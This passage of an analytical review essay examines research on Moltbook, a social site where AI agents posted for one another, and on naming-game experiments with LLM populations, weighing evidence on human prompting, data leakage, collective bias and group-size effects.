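The long-run figures in all of these models also hold only if conditions stay the same. On a real forum, owners switch models, new tools arrive, and useful habits may stop working, all of which change the probabilities used in the calculation. If owners upgraded their agents to a model with a prior of 0.3 for A, a chain with 10% errors would adjust within a few generations, but a chain in which agents paste old notes almost perfectly could keep the first model's custom long after everyone had stopped using that model. An experimenter who tested only the new model alone would then find a prior that didn't match the group's behaviour, and might conclude that the custom came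 from interaction, when interaction had only preserved it.

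## Moltbook: what people, prompts and agents contributed

Moltbook has given researchers millions of messages that agents posted for other agents to read, far more than any experiment described so far. But experimenters control their agents' instructions and know how many agents they have. On Moltbook, owners, the site's operators and even strangers could change what an agent posted, and nobody recorded when they did.

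### How an agent came to post

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joined. The owner sent it a link to the site's instruction file, SKILL.md. Following the instructions, the agent registered an account and sent back a link, and the owner confirmed ownership with a tweet. The file also included instructions to add a recurring task. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a second file from Moltbook and follow the instructions in it. In the OpenClaw software, this scheduled wake-up is called a heartbeat.

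At each heartbeat the agent read some posts and then posted, commented or did nothing. Its prompt also drew on SOUL.md, a persona file that set its tone, interests and limits. Agents could vote on posts and comments, and the votes an account received added up to its karma score. The models did not change, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in an article on the agents' supposed secret language.

People could intervene at nearly every step. According to WBUR (2026), owners normally direct their bots to a subject and other bots then join in. The site's operators suggested topics in SKILL.md, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Anyone with an account's API key, the password that software uses to log in, could bypass the model and post their own text.

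For the first few days, strangers could do this too. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which held the keys of about 1.5 million agents belonging to only about 17,000 human owners. According to Fortune, the researcher Gal Nagli could edit any post on the site and had his own agent register a million accounts. Moltbook went offline and came back on February 3 with every agent's login reset. Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

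### How large Crustafarianism was

The religion's founding post appeared on the evening of January 29 and began, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The next day, the owner rk described waking up to 43 prophets. All 64 seats later filled, and ClawHub's *Church of Molt*, a package of instructions for joining, offers newcomers the rank of Devout Crustafarian instead. To join, an agent runs a short script that registers it and saves its login details. Writing its own verse first is optional.

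So the 1,061 adherents on the church's website may include agents that ran one command because their owners told them to. On Moltbook itself, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted only 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the Crustafarian community over the site's first nine days. They describe a theology with a lobster god called Lorb, a view of consciousness as a kind of molting, and a hope of survival through backups of SOUL.md. That hope could have led agents to back up their files, but the study covers only posts and comments, so it can't show whether the religion changed what agents did as well as what they wrote.

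### Institutions within days, but few conversations

Zhang and colleagues studied 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in a paper presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They searched for keywords and found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy and 19,988 of religion, along with 50 communities devoted to religion. In the first two days, between 47% and 67% of the content concerned group identity, as agents introduced themselves. From the fifth day, governance (33%) and the economy (37%) made up most of the content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in three to five days the agents spontaneously developed the institutions that human societies took millennia to develop.

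Keyword counts measure talk about institutions, so an agent that proposes a constitution adds to the governance count even if no other agent reads the proposal. The change over time is also hard to interpret, because the site grew from 149 agents on January 30 to over 27,000 on February 5. The agents that talked about economics in the second week may not have been the ones that introduced themselves in the first.

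The study's other results suggest that few of these institutions had active members. Of the communities that agents created, 47.3% died within an hour. About 89% of comments replied directly to a post, fewer than one in a thousand went two or more levels deeper, and 51% were exact copies of a template. When one agent commented on another, the second commented back in only 4.1% of cases. Zhang and colleagues call this an "illusion of sociality".

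They also report that the agents that discuss consciousness most interact least, but their figures don't quite support this. The quarter of agents that used the most identity language had 22.1 partners on average, fewer than the 35.4 in the next quarter but more than the 18.0 in the quarter that used the least.

Low reciprocity is good evidence against friendship and sustained debate, but weaker evidence against culture, because an agent can pick up a phrase from a post without commenting on it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human behaviour or agents have a social life that looks very different from human conversation. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents, finds many of the same statistical regularities as in human communities, along with some distinctive patterns.

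Zhang and colleagues also found signs of people behind the accounts. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as indirect evidence that owners ran most agents interactively. But an agent running on a laptop that its owner closes at night would produce the same pattern without any prompting. About 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same instruction for minting a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times.

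### What posting times can reveal

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents that ran on their own from those that people prompted. An agent that relies on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt an agent twice in ten minutes and then go to bed. For every agent with at least five posts, the study calculates the coefficient of variation:

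CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Suppose one agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart. The average is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.08, so the coefficient of variation is 0.02. Another agent's posts are 0.2, 7, 1 and 11 hours apart. It posts almost as often, with an average interval of 4.8 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.1 and the coefficient 1.07. Ning Li classifies agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. With so few posts, the classification can depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Some software divides by the number of intervals instead of by one less, which would lower the second agent's coefficient to 0.93 and make it mixed.

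The latest version of the paper covers 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of them had posted five times. By this measure, 15.3% of those were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced.

Ning Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted press attention, and compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart. A theme counts as probably human-seeded if the account that started it had a coefficient above 1.0 or the theme's share of content fell by more than half.

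| Theme | Posting times of the first account | Share before the shutdown, relative to share after | Ning Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2 times | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9 times | Suggested by the site |
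| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6 times | Unclear |

From this, Ning Li concludes that the stories in the press were "overwhelmingly human-driven". That may well be true, but the timing is weaker evidence for it than it looks. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but such accounts were rare. If the four first accounts with known timing had been drawn at random from all the agents Ning Li could classify, there would have been about a 51% chance that none of them was autonomous (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

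An agent can also post irregularly without any prompting, since the heartbeat determines when it checks the site but not whether it posts. An agent that posts at random on half of its checks has a long-run coefficient of about 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth of them has about 0.95. A break in service raises the coefficient more. An agent with ten intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Ning Li gives for the shutdown, would have a coefficient of 1.58. The paper describes removing intervals of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this gap. Conversely, a person could schedule a script to post prepared text every four hours, and the account would look autonomous.

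The declines after the restart are also ambiguous. Ning Li treats a theme's decline as a sign that it depended on people, who had to log their agents in again. But talk of "my human" fell more than talk of Crustafarianism did, and Li attributes that larger fall to a disruption to the site's automatic suggestions. Other themes could have fallen for the same reason, and some may have faded because they were no longer new.

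Ning Li relies on the shutdown as the main check on the method, because the timing of an agent's posts turned out to be almost unrelated to the types of content it posted and the kind of owner it had. In a version of the paper dated five days earlier, with fewer agents, content and owner type were related to timing as expected. The paper gives two accounts of the restart. In one passage, human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In another, heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners did, which the paper uses to explain why 47.9% of agents looked autonomous over the next few days. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

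The account behind Crustafarianism posted irregularly, and its owner says the agent did everything overnight. Ning Li adds that the absurd tone and exact numbers of the founding post suggest a human writer, but language models easily write this way, so these features are weak evidence. The irregular schedule shows at most that a person often prompted the account, not that a person asked for a religion, and certainly not that a person wrote the theology.

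The method's results on spam are more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in roughly the first ten days, almost all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so someone was probably running them together. Three of the accounts also each wrote one of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, with titles such as "Awakening to Autonomy". The top post on the site scored 730,718, about 27 times the number of agents in the study, and one widely read post included working code for casting many votes at once. We therefore can't use the scores to tell what agents liked.

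### Whether agents adapted to one another

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether taking part in Moltbook changed how agents behaved. It defines socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. The study applied five measures to about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the period up to February 8.

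| Measure | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of meaning | The average meaning of posts on different days, and the similarity of individual posts | The average soon settled, but individual posts stayed diverse |
| Turnover of vocabulary | New and disappearing phrases of up to five words | Both continued at a steady rate |
| Inertia of individuals | Each agent's earlier and later posts | Modest changes in no common direction |
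| Persistence of influence | The agents at the centre of each day's comments | The leading agents kept changing |
| Consensus | Answers to 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts | Only one post received valid recommendations, and these differed |

Their most informative tests concern individual agents. To test the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones:

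net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

Suppose an agent's posts start at a distance of 0.40 from both groups. If its next posts are 0.35 from the popular group and 0.45 from the unpopular one, they have moved 0.05 closer to the first and 0.05 farther from the second, so its net progress is 0.10. An agent that ignores votes should average about zero. Li, Li and Zhou also shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation to see how much progress would appear by chance. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical and centred on zero.

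To test whether agents influenced one another, Li, Li and Zhou compared about 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with about 20 that it wrote afterwards. If commenting had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar to the post it commented on. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again there was hardly any difference. They conclude that agents interacted without influencing one another, and that what they posted depended on the underlying model or the initial prompt.

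This is much better evidence than counts of keywords or replies, because each test has a baseline. It counts strongly against the idea that Moltbook as a whole was turning its members into a community with common interests. But the tests could easily miss smaller kinds of learning. If an agent took up one new term and used it in one post out of 20, the average meaning of its posts would barely change. Lewis's study of the word *isnād* suggests that agents did borrow terms. The second test also leaves out what agents read without commenting. It includes only agents with dozens of posts in under two weeks, which favours heavy posters and possibly spammers.

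There are also several possible reasons why the agents did not respond to votes. An agent can respond to its score only if its harness retrieves the score and puts it in the prompt. Even then, agents would have had little reason to learn to copy popular posts, because a few accounts could inflate the scores.

The test of consensus is the weakest of the five because 30 of the 45 posts received no comments. That rate may not be unusual, since 65.6% of all posts in the larger dataset described below received none. In Li, Li and Zhou's own data, however, 81% of posts received at least one.

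### Norms and rewards in a longer record

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *MoltNet*, after following 148,335 agents for a month. They report that agents converged on community norms, enforced them and responded strongly to rewards.

To find norms, Feng and colleagues took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped similar posts together, and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. It found at least one such group in 130 communities. These patterns could come from learning, from agents arriving with the same instructions, or from scripts. The token-minting messages also seen in Zhang and colleagues' data made up 57.2% of all posts over the month and 96% of those on February 9. These messages, which Feng and colleagues used to check the judge's accuracy, fit a pattern perfectly because somebody had designed their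 format in advance.

Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the minting messages in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. One objected to "mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Some complaints came from communities that the messages had never reached. The agents were clearly reacting to what other accounts had posted, but people have complained about spam on forums for decades, so an agent could have learned this norm from its training data. The study doesn't report whether any account stopped posting the messages because of the complaints.

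Feng and colleagues seem to contradict Li, Li and Zhou on rewards. Feng and colleagues found each agent's highest-scoring post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% towards the middle of the ranking. They interpret this as agents posting more after a success. But if votes had no effect and the best post fell at a random point among an agent's n posts, the average share afterwards would be (n − 1) / 2n, which is 40% for an agent with five posts and close to 50% for one with a hundred. Only the most popular agents exceeded the share expected by chance, and only slightly. Their best posts may also have come early because the site received most of its attention then.

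Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their stated persona after their highest-scoring post than before it. This is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's result, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards what was popular. Votes may not have caused the drift. Agents' content drifted away from their personas during their first week anyway, and Feng and colleagues don't compare the change after the highest-scoring post with the change after a randomly chosen one. An agent that joined in the token minting on February 9 would also have counted as drifting.

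*The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the finding as drift towards "broader training-data behavior". That interpretation would support the mirror objection, but the measurements don't establish it, because they show only what the agents moved away from.

Personas explained little of what agents posted, even from the start. Feng and colleagues compared each post with its author's profile, using a threshold that only 5% of randomly paired posts and profiles would pass. Only 5.8% of real posts and 11% of comments passed. If owners controlled what their agents wrote about, they mostly didn't do it through these profiles. But an agent's public profile may differ from its SOUL.md, and owners could also give orders directly.

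The clearest sign of influence in *MoltNet* is within single threads. When a post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7% of the comments on it were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. Divisive topics may explain part of the difference, since they could provoke hostility even in agents that hadn't seen the post. But an agent that reads an insult has it in its prompt, so the insult probably has some effect. This is consistent with what Li, Li and Zhou found, because an agent can respond to a message in its prompt and write as it always did the next day, when the message is no longer there.

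### Human authorship, inertia and recall

Sceptical accounts of Moltbook often conflate the finding that people wrote or prompted much of the content with the finding that agents wrote it but did not influence one another. Either could be true without the other. An owner might tell an agent to found a church, after which hundreds of agents develop the doctrine together with no further human help. Or a thousand agents might post entirely on their own and ignore every reply.

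The first finding makes the second harder to interpret. Li, Li and Zhou treat every account as an agent driven by a language model. But a script for minting tokens will not change its message because another agent made a good argument. If people or scripts controlled many of the accounts, some of the inertia that Li, Li and Zhou measured came from people with something to sell.

Neither finding shows that the agents were reciting their training data. In one post that Willison quotes, an agent says its owner has just connected it to an Android phone and it has been scrolling through TikTok videos about airport crushes and Roblox drama. This had only just happened, so the agent can't have recalled it from pretraining, and it didn't need to learn it from other agents. Moltbook's own prompt was another source. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of content used phrases like "my human", and Ning Li traces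 this wording to the prompt, SKILL.md, which thousands of agents received at the same time.

Training data is still a likely source for much of the rest. Willison called the posts about consciousness and identity "the expected science fiction slop". Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, sorted the titles of more than 100,000 posts into six broad themes and found a notable concentration on these subjects. They ask whether such posts are "emergent reflection or patterns embedded in training data", and Zhang and colleagues likewise leave open whether agents shared beliefs or reproduced familiar patterns. Nobody has traced the posts to their sources in pretraining text.

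### The missing control group

Moltbook has no comparison group of agents that posted without reading one another. If posts about memory doubled in a week, agents might have copied one another, but the same rise could also have happened because the site changed its instructions, a newspaper story brought in owners with similar interests, or many agents switched to a new model.

The baselines Li, Li and Zhou used deal with some of this. Comparing the post an agent commented on with others from the same day controls for topics that everyone was discussing, but not for the agent's choice of what to comment on. If they had found that agents' later posts resembled the posts they had commented on, the agents might have been developing an interest that had led them to those posts.

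The shutdown can't serve as a control either. It stopped the agents from posting as well as from reading one another, so there is no record of what they would have written alone. After the restart, the logins, the mix of owners and the level of public attention had all changed.

Someone could still take the agents whose files survive and run each one alone, but a model since trained on Moltbook text would not be a fair substitute for the originals.

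## The naming-game experiments and the data-leakage dispute

The naming game is a laboratory set-up for studying how a group comes to share a word. Researchers write every instruction themselves and, unlike on Moltbook, can test the same agents alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with language models and reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that the groups formed conventions spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models might only have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. This would be data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test situation or its known result.

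### The game, round by round

The standard group has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, a program picks two of them at random. Each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what the other chose.

The agent reads a prompt about a "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2 and answers which letter Player 1 should pick to earn the most points. The prompt lists both players' choices and the payoffs from the agent's last five rounds, along with the agent's current score. It doesn't mention the group or that the partner changes. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, so the agents can't agree simply by picking the first one.

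Suppose an agent picks F in its first round and its partner picks J. Both lose 50 points. In the second round, the agent and its new partner both pick J, which brings the agent's score to 50. Its prompt now contains a failure with F and a success with J, but nothing about what the rest of the group is using. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, so if all 24 end up using J, they do so without any reward for agreement across the group.

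### Agreement, and a bias that single agents did not show

Ashery and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama models. With each model, every agent in a group came to use the same letter. This happened within 15 population rounds for three of the models, or about 360 pairings if a round is as long as in the researchers' later work. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in groups of up to 200 and when choosing from all 26 letters.

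The groups chose some letters more often than others, partly because the agents already had preferences. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, those with no history overwhelmingly picked A, and the groups settled on A too. But with a ten-letter list that left out A, agents running on Llama 2 and Claude showed no detectable preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured certain letters, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

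To find its source, they cut the list to two letters, Q and M. They also measured how many agents it took to overturn an established convention if those agents were *committed*, meaning they always played the other letter.

| Model | First choices of M by agents with no history | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
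| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 agents picked M slightly less than half the time at first, yet all 40 groups ended up using it. If both letters had been equally likely to win, the chance of all 40 groups choosing the same one would have been about one in 550 billion. Claude groups split 26 to 14, which is much weaker evidence, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With the letters F and J, Llama 3 groups split 24 to 16, which could easily happen by chance. Collective bias is therefore well established for some models and letters, but not for all.

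Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by giving single agents written histories. After one round, an agent almost always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's (99.4%) and switched to its partner's letter if it hadn't (97.3%). Neither letter had an advantage at that point, but M did by the third choice. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time.

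A small difference of this kind can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent that has matched once with M meets one that has matched once with Q. The M-user switches to Q with probability 0.841, and the Q-user switches to M with probability 0.936. The expected number of M-users in the pair therefore rises from 1 to 0.159 + 0.936, or about 1.1. Over many meetings, gains like this can lead the whole group to use M.

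Individual agents show no bias in their first choice, but they do show one in how they respond to a mixed record. In the experiment, agents acquired such records only by playing one another. A defender of the mirror objection can fairly say that training produced this response, but it is hard to describe it as human culture. The researchers found a similar bias when they had a version of Llama 3.1 with only pretraining choose between two random strings, XtmT2C and hsa1P6. The model first picked the two almost equally often, but with one round of history it favoured hsa1P6 by 63% to 37%. No human community has a custom about those strings, so the preference looks more like an accident of training than a copy of human culture.

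### Overturning a convention

In the experiments with committed agents, every ordinary agent began with a memory full of one letter. Ashery and colleagues counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent pairings matched on the other letter. The number of committed agents required ranged from one agent in 48 (2%) to 16 in 24 (67%). In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

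In most cases, the letter that usually won from a fresh start was also harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that began with everyone using Q moved to M even though no member was committed to M.

### The critique

Barrie and Törnberg make two criticisms. The first concerns a rule from the classical naming game, which is played by simple programs instead of language models. Each program keeps an inventory of words it has heard. A speaker says one of its words. If the listener already has that word, both delete all their others, and if not, the listener adds it. Barrie and Törnberg point to a line in the experiment's code that prunes inventories in this way. Pruning makes a later match on the same word more likely, so they consider it trivial that the models keep picking that word.

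Barrie and Törnberg's main criticism is about leakage. Economists and sociologists have written a great deal about coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice. A model that recognised such a game could act as the literature describes, and the group would agree without discovering anything. To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave its description to 14 of them, ten times each. They asked whether the game resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally.

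Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. GPT-4.1, for example, called it a pure coordination game, compared it to the formation of social conventions and predicted that players would "lock in" to the first choice that worked. It did not identify the game as the naming game. GPT-4.1 also scored all the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg then checked the scores by hand.

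They conclude that genuine self-organisation and the repetition of known results are "observationally equivalent", meaning that an observer would see the same behaviour in either case. They think disguising the letters with unusual symbols would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They see the same problem in any simulation in which language models reproduce a known result about groups. They also acknowledge that a similar problem arises with people, since research has found that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

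The survey shows what models can say about the game when asked, but it doesn't show that they used this knowledge while playing. Its first question encouraged them to look for a theory, while the original prompt did not. In the original experiment, agents also had to give their choice before any reasons, and each answer was limited to six tokens, so they could not have written out an analysis of coordination games first. They might still have used what they had learned without writing it down, so these constraints make leakage less direct but don't rule it out.

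Of the four models in the original experiment, Barrie and Törnberg's list includes Llama 3 and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 3.1, which produced the result that is hardest to explain by leakage.

### Whether pruning made agreement trivial

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend pruning as a standard part of the game. They argue that two agents can agree easily, but different pairs settle on different letters, and the more firmly each pair sticks to its own, the harder it is for the group to agree. They add that pruning treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why one letter wins more often than others.

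That last point is correct, but the defence does not make clear what pruning did to the language models. The published methods describe pruning only for the classical model. The language models were given the whole list and their last five rounds at every turn. If that description is complete, a model could always abandon a successful letter, and the criticism does not apply.

Later work by the same group suggests that pruning is unnecessary for agreement. Its simulated agents have no inventories and only forget their oldest round, yet they agree in nearly all the cases tested. Other researchers have used pruning with language models. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a successful exchange cuts both agents' inventories to one word. Barrie and Törnberg's point applies much better to that design.

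### Whether the models were following the textbook

Ashery and colleagues begin their discussion of leakage with GPT-4.1's answer. It describes two players who find a common choice and stick to it, so "globally" seems to refer to the pair. The researchers also asked several models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. This is unsurprising, because the prompt mentions only Player 1 and Player 2. But the answers make it less likely that the models had recognised the naming game in particular, since most papers about it involve large groups.

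They then argue that the strategy the models recommended would have prevented the result. If each agent kept the first letter that worked, the group would stay divided between pairs that had agreed on Q and pairs that had agreed on M.

A more flexible version of the strategy wouldn't be enough either. If every agent keeps its letter after a match and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 agents nearly always did after one round, a Q-user and an M-user who meet will swap letters. The number of users of each letter stays the same, so the group never reaches agreement. To reach it, agents have to slip occasionally, use more of their history, or treat the two letters differently. The models' advice therefore can't fully explain what the groups did. A critic could still say that the models had learned more about conventions than their answers showed.

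The argument from committed minorities is less convincing. Ashery and colleagues say that a committed minority could not have changed the outcome if the models were following a script towards a predetermined letter, or keeping an established convention because that is the textbook strategy. This rules out a fixed script, but not an agent that recognises a coordination game and tries to match its recent partners' choices. If each ordinary agent picked the letter that most of its last five partners chose, a committed minority of about 17% could convert everyone else in a large group, because each new convert makes the next conversion more likely. Claude needed 21% in both directions, which is close to this rule's prediction.

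The Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q even though they had no committed agents are much harder to explain by leakage. Each agent's memory contained only successes with Q, so all of them should have stayed with it under both the textbook strategy and the surveyed models' advice. Some agents tried M anyway, and the groups then settled on it. The supplement to the original paper describes another departure from textbook play, in which agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted losing points to make the partner lose points too.

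Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage can spoil other experiments. They informally tested models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most models generated explanations that attributed their choices to the existing literature, which documents a well-known pattern of human behaviour to copy. The naming game has no correct letter, which is partly why Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game.

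### What recognising the game can explain

An agent that recognises a coordination game has a reason to match its partner and to keep what works. The prompt gives it much the same reason by offering 100 points for a match. People have known for decades that such rewards produce conventions, so the groups' agreement is only modest evidence of anything new. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports compatible results. Every model that reached agreement did so at least twice as fast as the classical naming game, and the fastest did so 28 times as fast. Prior knowledge of such games might explain the speed, but so might a simple tendency to copy recent text.

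Agents can settle on a shared name without being awarded points. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) shows a run in which a group of GPT-4o agents did so in a naming game with no explicit rewards. Removing the payoffs takes away one of the clearest signs that this is a coordination game, but the prompt still contains the names that other agents recently used, which makes those names more likely to come next.

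Recognition is much worse at explaining which letter wins. The literature on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, so an agent that knew all of it would still have to pick one. Leakage in Barrie and Törnberg's sense therefore doesn't explain why 40 out of 40 groups chose M, or why a convention on Q was so much easier to overturn. Agreement alone may not distinguish emergence from leakage, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about the details.

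This rebuts the narrow charge that the models were repeating a known result, but not the broader mirror objection that dispositions from training decided the outcome. The evidence on collective bias suggests that to a large extent they did. Leakage also becomes a bigger problem over time, because the training data of models trained after May 2025 may include the paper by Ashery and colleagues, which reports the winning letters.

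### Larger groups and the loss of chance

In October 2025, the three researchers and a physicist, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, reported what happens as groups grow. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied 11 pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", with four models. Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so they first measured how a single model responds to every possible history. With two words, each round has four possible outcomes, and a memory of up to five rounds gives

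1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

histories. For each one, they recorded the probability that the model would pick each word, and then simulated agents that drew from these probabilities. As a check, they compared the probabilities for 64 histories with answers from a live model. Four differed significantly, when about three would be expected to by chance.

In the experiments, groups of 24 agents differed from agents with no history in three ways. Some groups strengthened a preference the agents already had. Others developed a preference where the agents had been neutral. In a few cases, the group settled on the word its members had initially liked less. For example, Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" in their first choice, but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

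These biases were stronger in larger groups. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but across four increasing group sizes, the proportion of runs that ended in agreement on "African" was 0.626, 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00. For every pair of words, all groups above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", often didn't agree on either word.

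As with a majority rule, early accidents matter less the larger the group, and slight differences in how agents respond to their histories then decide the result. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term covers agents whose history changes, and the second covers agents that arrive at k. The equation has no element of chance, so a very large group whose members all start with empty memories can have only one outcome.

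This partly supports the mirror objection, because path dependence disappears in these large groups and someone who has measured a single copy of the model can predict the convention before the agents meet. But it also refutes the version of the objection that says interaction contributes nothing. GPT-4o agents asked alone would have split about evenly between "White" and "African", whereas in a large enough group they all said "African". In simple models, differences between runs are a sign of mutual influence, but looking for them here would not have revealed this effect because all the runs ended the same way.

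A group's history can still matter if the group starts from a different state. The researchers calculate that agreement on "White" is also stable for GPT-4o, so a large group in which everyone already used "White" would keep using it, even though a new group would never arrive at it.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, add that the classical naming game can strengthen a bias but, as far as they know, cannot create or reverse one. They also tested a variant in which agents briefly explained their choices. Bias again emerged from a neutral start and grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether bias can reverse in this variant. They call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between the members' first preferences and the group's choice, not a conflict with human values.

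### Whether the result is a norm

Anagnou and Salge (2026), two University of Hertfordshire researchers who were not involved in the dispute, propose a stricter standard in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They count a regularity as a norm if members of a group keep it going by affecting things that matter to one another, and if similar groups can settle on different versions of it. By this definition, the original 24-agent game produced a norm, although it met the second condition only weakly because of the collective bias. Above the group size at which the outcome becomes certain, they call the regularity *social scaffolding* rather than a norm, meaning that the agents' influence on one another pushes every group to the same outcome.

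The large groups still have a convention, since "White" would have earned them just as many points. But Anagnou and Salge also object that the experimenters gave the agents their goal by telling them to maximise their points, and this criticism applies to conventions as well as norms. The game shows that agents can maintain a norm when somebody gives them a reason to, but it provides no evidence about which norms they would form from their own preferences. It therefore shows almost nothing about their values, since an agent that keeps playing M to collect 100 points gives up nothing for the sake of M.

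Real groups of agents may also run on several different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), models from seven families played the naming game in mixed groups, and the stronger model's convention took over. The proposed explanation is that models repeat whatever the majority of their memory contains, and larger models do so more strongly. The weaker models therefore end up with a convention that came from another agent's dispositions rather than their own, which is social influence in the ordinary sense even if training produced the dispositions on both sides.

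### Predicting a network from one agent

The group-size study assumed that any agent could meet any other, but on a social network an agent sees only the accounts it follows. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested in November whether measurements of a single agent still predict the group's behavior on such a network. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. Some agents began by sharing a political post. The prompt for each of the others included how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and the agent decided whether to share it too. If it declined, it got another chance whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

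Baumann and Starnini first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of the k accounts it follows have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination, which took about two million queries per post. If an agent ends up with m sharing contacts and has considered the post at each step along the way, the probability that it has shared is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

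For example, an agent with a 20% chance of sharing at each of three steps shares with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

With these measurements, they could closely predict how far a post would spread in the full simulation and how many initial sharers it needed to reach most of the network. The predictions failed when they left out how many accounts an agent followed. An agent that saw two of ten contacts share a post almost never shared it (1% of the time at most), but one that saw the same proportion, 20 of 100, shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

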